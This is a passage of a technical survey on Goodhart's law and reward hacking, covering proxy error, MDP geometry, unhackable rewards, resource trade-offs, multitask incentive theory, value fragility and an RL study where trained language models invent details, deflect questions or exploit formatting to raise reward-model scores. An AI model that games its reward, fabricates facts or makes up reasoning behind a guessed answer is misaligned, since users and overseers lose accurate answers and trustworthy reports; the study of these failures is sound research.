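Error that depends on true value can do harm even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, and adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 for those in between. A score of 6 could come from an answer worth 6, but those are about one in a billion, and mediocre answers with a large enough error are far more common. As selection gets stricter, the average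 true value of the selected answers therefore approaches a fixed limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because mediocre answers worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. If the noise were the same size for every answer and independent of true value, the average would grow without limit.

If worse answers tend to have larger errors, selecting for a high score can push true value to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which true value is never negative and averages 1. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when the true value is lower. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about one ten-thousandth. If it is 1/x³, the average is about one millionth. The lighter tail does more damage here because a very large error is then even stronger evidence that the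 answer is bad. Developers therefore need to know which answers a reward model overrates as well as the tail of its error, so they have to check high-scoring answers by some other means.

### Why a path can turn against the true objective

True value can also rise and then fall without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each choice. If there are finitely many states and actions, a list of numbers can describe how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward.

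Each policy is a point in space, and each reward function is a direction in which value increases. The possible points form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Some changes are impossible, such as spending more time on everything at once, so Karwowski and colleagues first project each reward onto the directions in which a policy can change. The angle between two projected rewards measures how differently they rank policies, and it is zero exactly when the rankings are identical.

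For example, an assistant might have one state and three actions: waiting, writing code and writing tests. The proxy rewards for these actions are 0, 2 and 1, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The shares of time spent on the three actions must add up to one, so we project each set of rewards by subtracting its average of 1. This gives the directions (−1, 1, 0) for the proxy and (−1, 0, 1) for the true reward, which are 60 degrees apart.

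Suppose the assistant initially spends 60% of its time waiting, 20% writing code and 20% writing tests. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace waiting with code, which also raises the true value from 0.6 to 1.2. When no waiting time is left, the path is at the boundary of the polytope, and the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace tests with code. This raises the proxy from 1.8 to 2 but lowers the true value to 1.

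If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the first stretch of the path, through the interior, always improves true value. At each boundary the path has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective. The proxy also rises less per unit of distance after each turn, so later stretches are more likely to reduce true value. A small angle makes this less likely.

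Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each true reward, they made ten proxies at different angles to it by mixing in a second random reward in varying proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate depends on how they chose the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in deployed systems.

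### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from it. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step might reduce true value. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is therefore to stop at the first step where

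gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ · length of the projected proxy

In the assistant example, the proxy rises at its full rate until waiting runs out, and then at half that rate. The stopping threshold is 0.87, the sine of 60 degrees, so the rule stops when the rate halves, with true value at its peak of 1.2. A developer who wrongly believed that θ was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34, continue past the peak and end with a true value of 1.

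If θ is a correct bound, the rule prevents any fall, and it did so in all the paper's experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it guards against every candidate true reward within θ of the proxy, although only one of them is the actual true reward. For example, if the assistant's true objective were simply time spent on code, which is 30 degrees from the proxy, the rule would stop at 0.8 when continuing would have reached 1.

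Estimating visit frequencies for a large model takes a lot of computation, and the estimates are noisy. Bounding the angle θ is harder. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound with a costly but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. If that evaluation left out an unmeasured property, the angle would look smaller than it is, and the rule would stop optimisation too late to protect that property.

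### When a proxy can never mislead

A proxy that is incomplete but never ranks a worse policy above a better one might avoid the problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether such proxies exist. It defines two reward functions as *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Even if two functions are unhackable, one may give equal scores to policies that the other scores differently.

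"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. It proves that, over all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy identically unless one gives all policies the same value. Apart from that exception, an unhackable proxy cannot omit anything that affects the true ranking.

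The geometric picture shows why the condition is so strict. Let a and b be arrows of length one along the projected proxy and the projected true reward. A small step in the direction a − b changes the proxy in proportion to 1 − a·b and the true value in proportion to a·b − 1. If the arrows differ at all, even by one degree, the proxy rises and the true value falls. A policy that gives every action some probability can take this step because it lies inside the polytope.

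The theorem covers any set of policies that contains such an interior region, however small. It therefore still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

Finite sets of policies allow useful exceptions. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which gives eight deterministic policies. All three rooms matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because cleaning more of the counted rooms always makes up for skipping the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

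The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. Among the eight deterministic policies, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy caused only ties.

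Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, an unhackable proxy exists that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same value. They gradually change the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become tied, and stop before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The result has limited use in designing a proxy because the construction starts from the true reward, which the developer does not have.

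A hackable proxy does not always cause harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the requirement for unhackability as "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training might never visit. Any proxy at an angle to the true reward is hackable over all stochastic policies, yet in experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, true value rose and then fell in only about a fifth of runs.

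Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise a reward should restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation. The most drastic restriction is to use the proxy only to choose among a few finished models. Ten models give only 45 pairs to compare, and people can test each model for properties that the proxy doesn't measure.

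## Why optimisation takes resources from what is not measured

Optimising a proxy that measures some properties perfectly can still make others worse, because properties often compete for a limited resource. A page has room for only so many recommended videos, and viewers have only so much time. In the previous section, an assistant with no idle time left could write more code only by writing fewer tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a general model of this competition, in which harm occurs without any measurement error.

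### A model with limited resources

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each property people care about. Each property has a lowest possible value. True utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise whenever any property rises, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous, so a small change in the state changes utility and cost only slightly.

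The proxy depends on only some of the properties and increases with each of those. An AI system moves through the feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest feasible value. The model does not specify which route the system takes.

Under Theorem 1, a system that settles in one state has every unmeasured property at its lowest possible value. Suppose the system has settled but diversity, which is unmeasured, is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly frees some of the resource, because resource use rises with every property. The proxy stays the same, because it does not include diversity. The system can then use the freed resource to increase a measured property such as revenue, and since resource use is continuous, a small enough increase is feasible. This increase raises the proxy, so the original state did not maximise it and the system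 cannot have settled there.

This argument works only if lowering the unmeasured property frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy. A tactful answer may take no longer to write than a tactless one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect optimisation to remove the tact.

The proof does not use true utility, so, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the theorem also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, but developers optimise y because the two have tended to rise together. If x and y use the same resource, a system that settles will leave x at its minimum, however strong the initial correlation was.

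### A recommender with four properties

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four properties can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of a property uses up more of that limit than the last. The designers' proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

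The table shows a platform that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The starting values are invented, and no property can fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement equally, and uses spare resources before it takes any from diversity or well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
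| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting level | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so revenue and engagement can grow at no one's expense. Once the total reaches 100, every further gain comes out of diversity and well-being. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on each property's *sensitivity*, the true utility it adds per unit of resource in the current state:

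sensitivity of property i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example the sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), so it falls as the property grows. When the exchange begins, the sensitivity is 0.13 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no exchange can raise true utility further. At (7, 7, 1, 1) they are 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity, so the exchange loses seven units of utility for each unit it gains. The proxy does not include this loss, so the system continues until it can take no more from the unmeasured properties.

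Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four properties as the proxy. In each case, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### How far true utility can fall

The fall in the table stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which true utility can end up as low as one likes, provided that some unmeasured property can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are possible with the available resources and worth at least u is *compact*, ignoring the lowest possible values of the properties. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or brings utility below u.

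The proof builds on the exchange in Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can raise the proxy further by reducing an unmeasured property, if that property's minimum is low enough. No state with true utility of u or more has a proxy value that high, so a system that maximises the proxy must end up with true utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, a system can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

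Diminishing sensitivity can guarantee compactness. The guarantee holds if properties contribute separately to utility and to cost, each property's sensitivity shrinks towards zero without ever rising as the property grows, and the cost of an extra unit never drops below some positive amount.

An example from Neth shows how much the outcome depends on the properties' lower bounds. It has two properties, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and the resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. The system starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. If y cannot fall below 0, the system ends with x at 4.25 and a true utility of 4.25, slightly more than at the start. If y can fall to −10, the system gives up ten more units of beauty to raise x by another 0.07, to 4.32, and true utility falls to about −5.7.

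### Comparing the end with the start

Neth objects that compactness is too weak a condition to explain why proxies do harm. In the happiness example, compactness holds whatever the lower bounds are, yet with a bound of 0, optimisation leaves things better than before. The theorem describes what would happen if the bounds were low enough, but they may not be.

Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than zero, then the set of states worth at least zero includes every feasible state. The feasible states extend downwards without limit, so this set is not compact. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps all values between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and optimising x still leads to the same corner, but the condition now fails. True utility with a lower bound cannot fall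 without limit, but it can still fall a long way, and a useful condition should cover that case.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmeasured property is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, a system that settles after maximising the proxy leaves all unmeasured properties at their minimums, so it cannot have reached a best state. The recommender meets this condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). However, a system can still improve on its starting state without reaching the best one. For example, a platform that started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with a true utility of 12, would gain from ending at 14.14.

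*Actual Balance* rules out such gains. It requires some unmeasured property to start above its minimum, and the start to be better than every feasible state in which that property is at its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this proves that a system that settles ends up worse than it began. The recommender meets the condition if it starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), because true utility can reach at most 17.32 without any diversity. It fails the condition at (2, 2, 6, 6), where true utility is only 16, even though optimisation lowers true utility from there too. The proof would also work with a weaker requirement, that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the unmeasured properties are at their minimums. Those states are worth at most 14.14, so (2, 2, 6, 6) meets the weaker requirement.

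Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than the starting state, so both apply to utilities with a floor. Whether a real system meets these conditions is a matter of judgement. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for a complete lack of significance, the department should expect to end up worse off.

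All of these results concern the long run, and none establishes how soon the harm begins. In the table, true utility stays above its starting level until the proxy has made almost 99% of its possible gain. A more wasteful system could go straight from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (3, 3, 0, 0), which raises the proxy from 4 to 6 and cuts true utility from 16 to 6. Both routes are consistent with the theorems, so a developer cannot use the theorems to predict whether the harm will begin after a hundred training steps or only long after the run has ended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to revise the proxy in time, though Neth doubts that developers could measure enough to do so.

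### Paying people for what an employer can measure

Economists had already analysed the same problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should reward someone whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect their pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills in the tests.

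Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills exactly and the teaching of higher-order thinking not at all. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ · d

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of each kind of teaching, and d is how much higher-order teaching each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, although the measurement is perfect and basic skills are valuable. The two kinds of teaching may also support each other. If each unit of basic-skills teaching brings an extra half unit of the other kind, d is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to 2. Noisy measurement makes the best bonus smaller for a teacher who dislikes risk, but does not change its sign.

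In another example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner hires a contractor for whom careful work and fast work are perfect substitutes. The homeowner can measure only speed, but a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how it is split between care and speed, so under a fixed wage the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. Any bonus for speed makes the contractor put all effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

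They cite patterns in real contracts that fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees, for instance, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus. Franchisees also bear any loss in the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, so they have a reason not to sacrifice it for immediate sales. Such comparisons are only suggestive, since franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

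The theory implies that a more accurate measure does not by itself justify stronger optimisation. Even if a reward model scored helpfulness perfectly, training a language model on that score could still weaken other qualities that compete with helpfulness for space in the answer.

### Effort and evaluation in AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among N qualities of its work. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation covers only K of the N qualities, with weights rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities with these *effective weights*:

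measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

Their main result is that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want. It puts in strictly less if the agent's allocation and the designer's ideal one both give every quality some effort. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for all the others. If the agent gave an unmeasured quality more than the ideal effort, it would have to give every other quality more than the ideal too, which would exceed the budget.

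Suppose the evaluation measures two of four qualities, all the weights are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer wants a quarter of the effort spent on each quality, but the agent spends 40% on each measured quality and 10% on each unmeasured one.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the *distortion index*, Dᵢ. They propose computing it before deployment, using the reward model's gradients or experiments that vary its inputs to find rᵢ, and experts or user studies to find wᵢ. For instance, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, user satisfaction gets a high index, which would predict flattery.

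Qualities compete for the same budget, so an index above 1 does not necessarily mean that a measured quality gets too much effort, although the paper claims it does. If three equally important qualities have indices of 3, 1.2 and 0.5 and the same square-root returns, the agent gives them 84%, 13% and 2% of its effort. The quality with an index of 1.2 therefore gets well under its ideal third. The correct threshold lies between the lowest and highest index, and is about 1.9 in this example. The index is also 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality, so it cannot be used to identify which of them most needs protection. Wang and Huang report no experiments that test the index's predictions.

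They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, whether the agent uses it correctly, and a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. If every pair counts, 10 tools involve at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. In general, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. This result depends on the assumption that a fixed share of pairs add a quality. If each tool interacts with only a few others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities may grow no faster than the number of tools, and coverage need not decline.

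Even when coverage does decline, distortion need not grow, contrary to the paper's further conclusion. If the earlier example had 100 qualities instead of four and the evaluation still covered two, each unmeasured quality would get 94% of its ideal effort instead of 40%, and the loss in total value would fall from 5% to 1%. This happens because extra effort on the two measured qualities brings diminishing returns. If λ is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the same increase in qualities raises the loss from 29% to 79%. The effect of more tools therefore depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to the designer's objective when the evaluation does not reward it.

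Wang and Huang present under-investment as a consequence of finite evaluation under any alignment method, but their result also depends heavily on other assumptions. The most important is that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight. A single score could in principle combine all N qualities with the right weights, and the agent would then divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted, but nobody knows how to construct such a score for a complex task. The proof also assumes that each unit of effort improves only one quality, whereas better reasoning may improve both measured accuracy and unmeasured coherence. Wang and Huang expect such overlaps to weaken the effect without removing it, but they don't prove this, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of complementary tasks suggests that an unmeasured quality could even improve.

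### Proxies that include every property

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that heavily optimising a slightly wrong version of it would produce a worthless world. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that the examples in his original post all leave out one dimension of value, such as boredom or consciousness. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding every missing dimension to the proxy may not be enough to prevent this outcome.

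They imagine developers who can guarantee that a system's values resemble human values in some specified way, and then let the system optimise without limit. They call the system's values *η-catastrophic* if every method of optimising them eventually brings expected human value down to η or lower, and simply *catastrophic* if every method eventually brings it down to the lowest possible level.

In the attributes framework, the developers guarantee that the system's objective increases with every property people value, but it may trade these properties off differently than people would. The outcome depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no property can increase without another decreasing. If the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. The paper's example is an agent that runs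 a restaurant and whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and optimising some proxy that rewards both properties leads there.

The four-property recommender shows how much the weights matter. If the proxy includes all four properties but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others, the system ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a true utility of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.14 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being. Smaller errors in the weights do much less damage. True utility ends at 19.0 if revenue and engagement have twice the weight of diversity and well-being, and at 16.6 if they have five times the weight. Both results are above the starting level of 16.

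Including every property in the proxy also limits the damage in this example. The worst state on the frontier has one property at 10 and the rest at zero, so no proxy that rewards all four can end with a true utility below 10. A fully catastrophic proxy requires a feasible set whose shape Cross and colleagues describe as not very natural.

Their finite framework uses a list of states, each of which people value between 0 and 1, instead of resources or properties. The developers guarantee that the system's values differ from human values for at most a fraction β of the states. If people do not value all states equally and value none at 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is large enough to allow an error in at least one state. The proof sets the system's value for the worst state to 1 and leaves its other values correct. Optimisation then leads to the worst state because the system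 values every other state below 1.

For example, suppose two trains approach a railway junction with two switches, each of which can send one of the trains straight on or make it turn.

| Switches | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four states but still causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million states, and if the system were wrong about only one, a test of 1,000 random states would have less than a 0.1% chance of including it. The requirement is less strict if people consider some states perfect. Provided that people give the states at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

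### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they say this does not make them likely. In a version of the framework with continuous states, they construct a catastrophic proxy by adding a narrow spike of high value at the worst state. They call this construction unnatural and expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if the developers' guarantee were strong. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values.

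The errors of trained systems may well differ from those in the proofs. A contributor to *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares omitting consciousness from a list of values to forgetting that faces have nostrils. Someone describing a face in writing might make that mistake, but a machine-learning system trained on faces usually produces something recognisable. The contributor therefore guesses that learned values, though imperfect, would preserve much more of what matters than a written list. This argument is reasonable for typical outputs but weaker for heavily optimised ones, because optimisation favours states that the learned values overrate.

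Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address likelihood more directly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They treat the true reward as a random variable and measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about it. They define a catastrophe as a result well below what an untrained system would achieve. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that optimises a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

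Their conclusion relies on the premise that competently pursuing an unrelated goal is far worse than acting at random. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The premise is plausible for a system with that much power over its surroundings, but much less so for a model that only writes answers, because pursuing an unrelated goal may then produce nothing worse than useless text.

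In both papers, the danger comes from strong optimisation. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

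## Which unmeasured properties language models lose

The resource models in the previous section predict that optimisation will degrade unmeasured properties, but not which properties of a language model are most at risk. In experiments, some properties collapse after a hundred training examples, some stay level for hundreds of training steps, and a few improve. The outcome depends on how the proxy scores answers that have the property and on whether training changes parameters the property depends on.

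### Three kinds of loss

Sometimes the proxy rewards a model for losing an unmeasured property. If judges tend to choose confident answers, a reward model fitted to their choices may score an invented fact above an admission of uncertainty, and optimisation then makes such admissions rarer.

In other cases the proxy gives the same score whether or not the property is present. Wang and colleagues call a set of behaviours with the same score an equivalence class. The exact optimum would leave the relative odds of behaviours within a class unchanged, but real training may drift towards whichever behaviour is easiest to produce. For example, if a grader checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a model can guess the answer and make up the reasoning.

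Training can also disturb a property on prompts that the proxy never scores, because the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. For example, fine-tuning a model on maths problems changes parameters that also help it refuse dangerous requests. A more accurate maths score would not prevent this collateral damage.

Developers can tell these cases apart fairly easily by comparing the proxy's scores for answers that differ only in the property, and by measuring the property on prompts unlike any used in training.

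### How a parameter change affects other behaviour

Let q(θ) measure some property of a model with parameters θ, and let δ be the change that training makes to them. For a small change,

q(θ + δ) − q(θ) ≈ ∇q · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient ∇q gives the rate at which q changes with each parameter, and the matrix H of second derivatives describes how those rates change. The small training step that raises the proxy R fastest is δ = η∇R, where η is the step size. The first term is then η∇q · ∇R, which is negative if the directions that raise the proxy tend to lower q.

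If earlier training brought q to a local maximum, ∇q is zero and only the second term remains. The drop in q then grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a tenth as far in the same direction causes about a hundredth of the drop. A property that nobody trained for, such as variety, need not be at a maximum, so its first-order change can be positive or negative. This is one reason some unmeasured properties improve.

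Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply this expansion to safety. They measure a property by the average log-probability the model gives to ideal responses, and assume the starting model matches the ideal distribution exactly. The property then falls by about ½ δᵀFδ. The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly each direction of parameter change affects the model's output probabilities.

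They argue that only a few directions in parameter space matter much for safety, so a random update would be almost harmless. In a model with a billion parameters and ten sensitive directions, those ten would, on average, account for a hundred-millionth of the update's squared length.

Training updates are not random, however. Springer and colleagues show that a training path can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bend into them, because the gradient changes as the model moves. Suppose the path has no initial speed in a sensitive direction but accelerates into it at rate γ. After time t it has moved γt²/2 in that direction. If the curvature there is λ, the loss is

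½ λ (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 16, so finding no damage early in a run is weak evidence that none will appear later. The formula applies only early in training, while its approximations hold.

The assumption that the model starts at a maximum may also fail. Developers usually train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. At the best compromise between helpfulness h and safety s, with weights a and b, the gradients cancel:

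a∇h + b∇s = 0, so ∇s = −(a/b)∇h

Unless both gradients are zero, further training on helpfulness alone lowers safety in proportion to the distance moved, rather than to the square of that distance. Springer and colleagues state that their main results hold under weaker conditions than exact optimality, but a compromise between helpfulness and safety would still protect safety less than a true maximum would.

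### What two reward models rewarded

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* directly compares properties that a proxy penalises with properties that it ignores. In economics, rent-seeking means getting income from a regulator's decisions without producing anything of value. The study defines the *rent* in an answer as its proxy score minus its gold score, both measured in standard deviations of the scores before reinforcement learning.

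The researchers trained two policies, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They trained each against two proxies, one built on each of the same base models. The Qwen-based proxy learned faster, so they trained it on fewer comparisons so that both proxies ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and separate judge models agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of policy and proxy three times, for 600 steps per run, with a KL penalty.

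The share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not back was

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

The share of the proxy gain with no matching gain in the gold score ended at 41% and 43% for the Qwen policy and 61% and 66% for the Llama policy. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the proxy score kept rising. Across the main runs, the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this plateau to the KL penalty.

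Particular properties can change a lot while the gold score stays level. The researchers asked each policy 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. They also repeated the factual questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The last column below shows how many percentage points more often the policy chose that wrong answer when the user suggested it, counting only responses that committed to either the right answer or the wrong one.

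| Policy | Proxy | Correct | No answer | Invented details | Rise in wrong answers after a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | 57 |
| Llama | before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | 64 |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% | 97% | 49 |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% | 100% | 67 |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 21% | 67% | 17% | 52 |
| Llama | Llama-based | 2% | 98% | 30% | 60 |

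Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy answered almost every question, and they made up details 97% to 100% of the time when asked about nonexistent things. This was already common before training, so the rate rose by only 14 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 5 for the Llama policy. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy made up details much less often, but only because they stopped answering. One deflected 67% of ordinary factual questions and the other 98%, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

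The proxies' scores largely account for this difference. Before training, the Qwen-based proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty, while their gold scores were 0.80 to 1.12 lower. The Llama-based proxy came to score the Qwen policy's answers higher when they contained no invented details. However, in the Llama policy's answers it initially scored invented details 0.56 above honest uncertainty, and that policy still invented far less after training. Scores measured before training therefore predict the outcome imperfectly, perhaps because a policy can learn another kind of response, such as deflection, that the original comparison did not include.

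Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, did not grow. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response followed a wrong suggestion, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower when it did. The effect of a suggestion stayed within 9 points of its starting level in every combination of policy and proxy. The evidence is weak for the Llama policy with the Llama-based proxy, because that policy committed to very few answers. In the other cases, the result fits the theory that a property the proxy ignores need not change, even if it strongly affects true quality.

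The cause of the rent also varied. The researchers removed formatting such as lists and headings and scored the answers again. They estimated that formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when both policy and proxy came from the Qwen family, but at most 4% with the Llama-based proxy. A general rule against heavy formatting would therefore have helped with the Qwen proxy but made almost no difference with the Llama-based one.

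### Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones

The study also tested whether occasional checks with the gold score could limit rent. In an *audit*, the gold score replaced the proxy score, and the answer paid a fine if its rent exceeded a tolerance:

reward = gold score − F · max(0, rent − tolerance)

The tolerance was the level that 90% of answers stayed below before training. The researchers kept the audit probability multiplied by F equal to 1, so the expected fine on a given excess was the same whether audits were rare or frequent. This experiment used the Qwen policy and the Qwen-based proxy. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which judge models preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's.

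| Answers audited | Fine rate F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| all | 0 | 75.7% |

A tenfold rise in audit probability raised the win rate by about 4 points. Rare audits with large fines cut the unbacked share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20% but hardly improved the answers. A narrower gap between proxy and gold scores is therefore not enough to show that quality has risen. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few very large fines dominated the training updates when audits were rare. Auditing 5% of answers without a fine gave a win rate of 68.0%, so most of the gain at that rate came from the fine rather than the additional gold scores.

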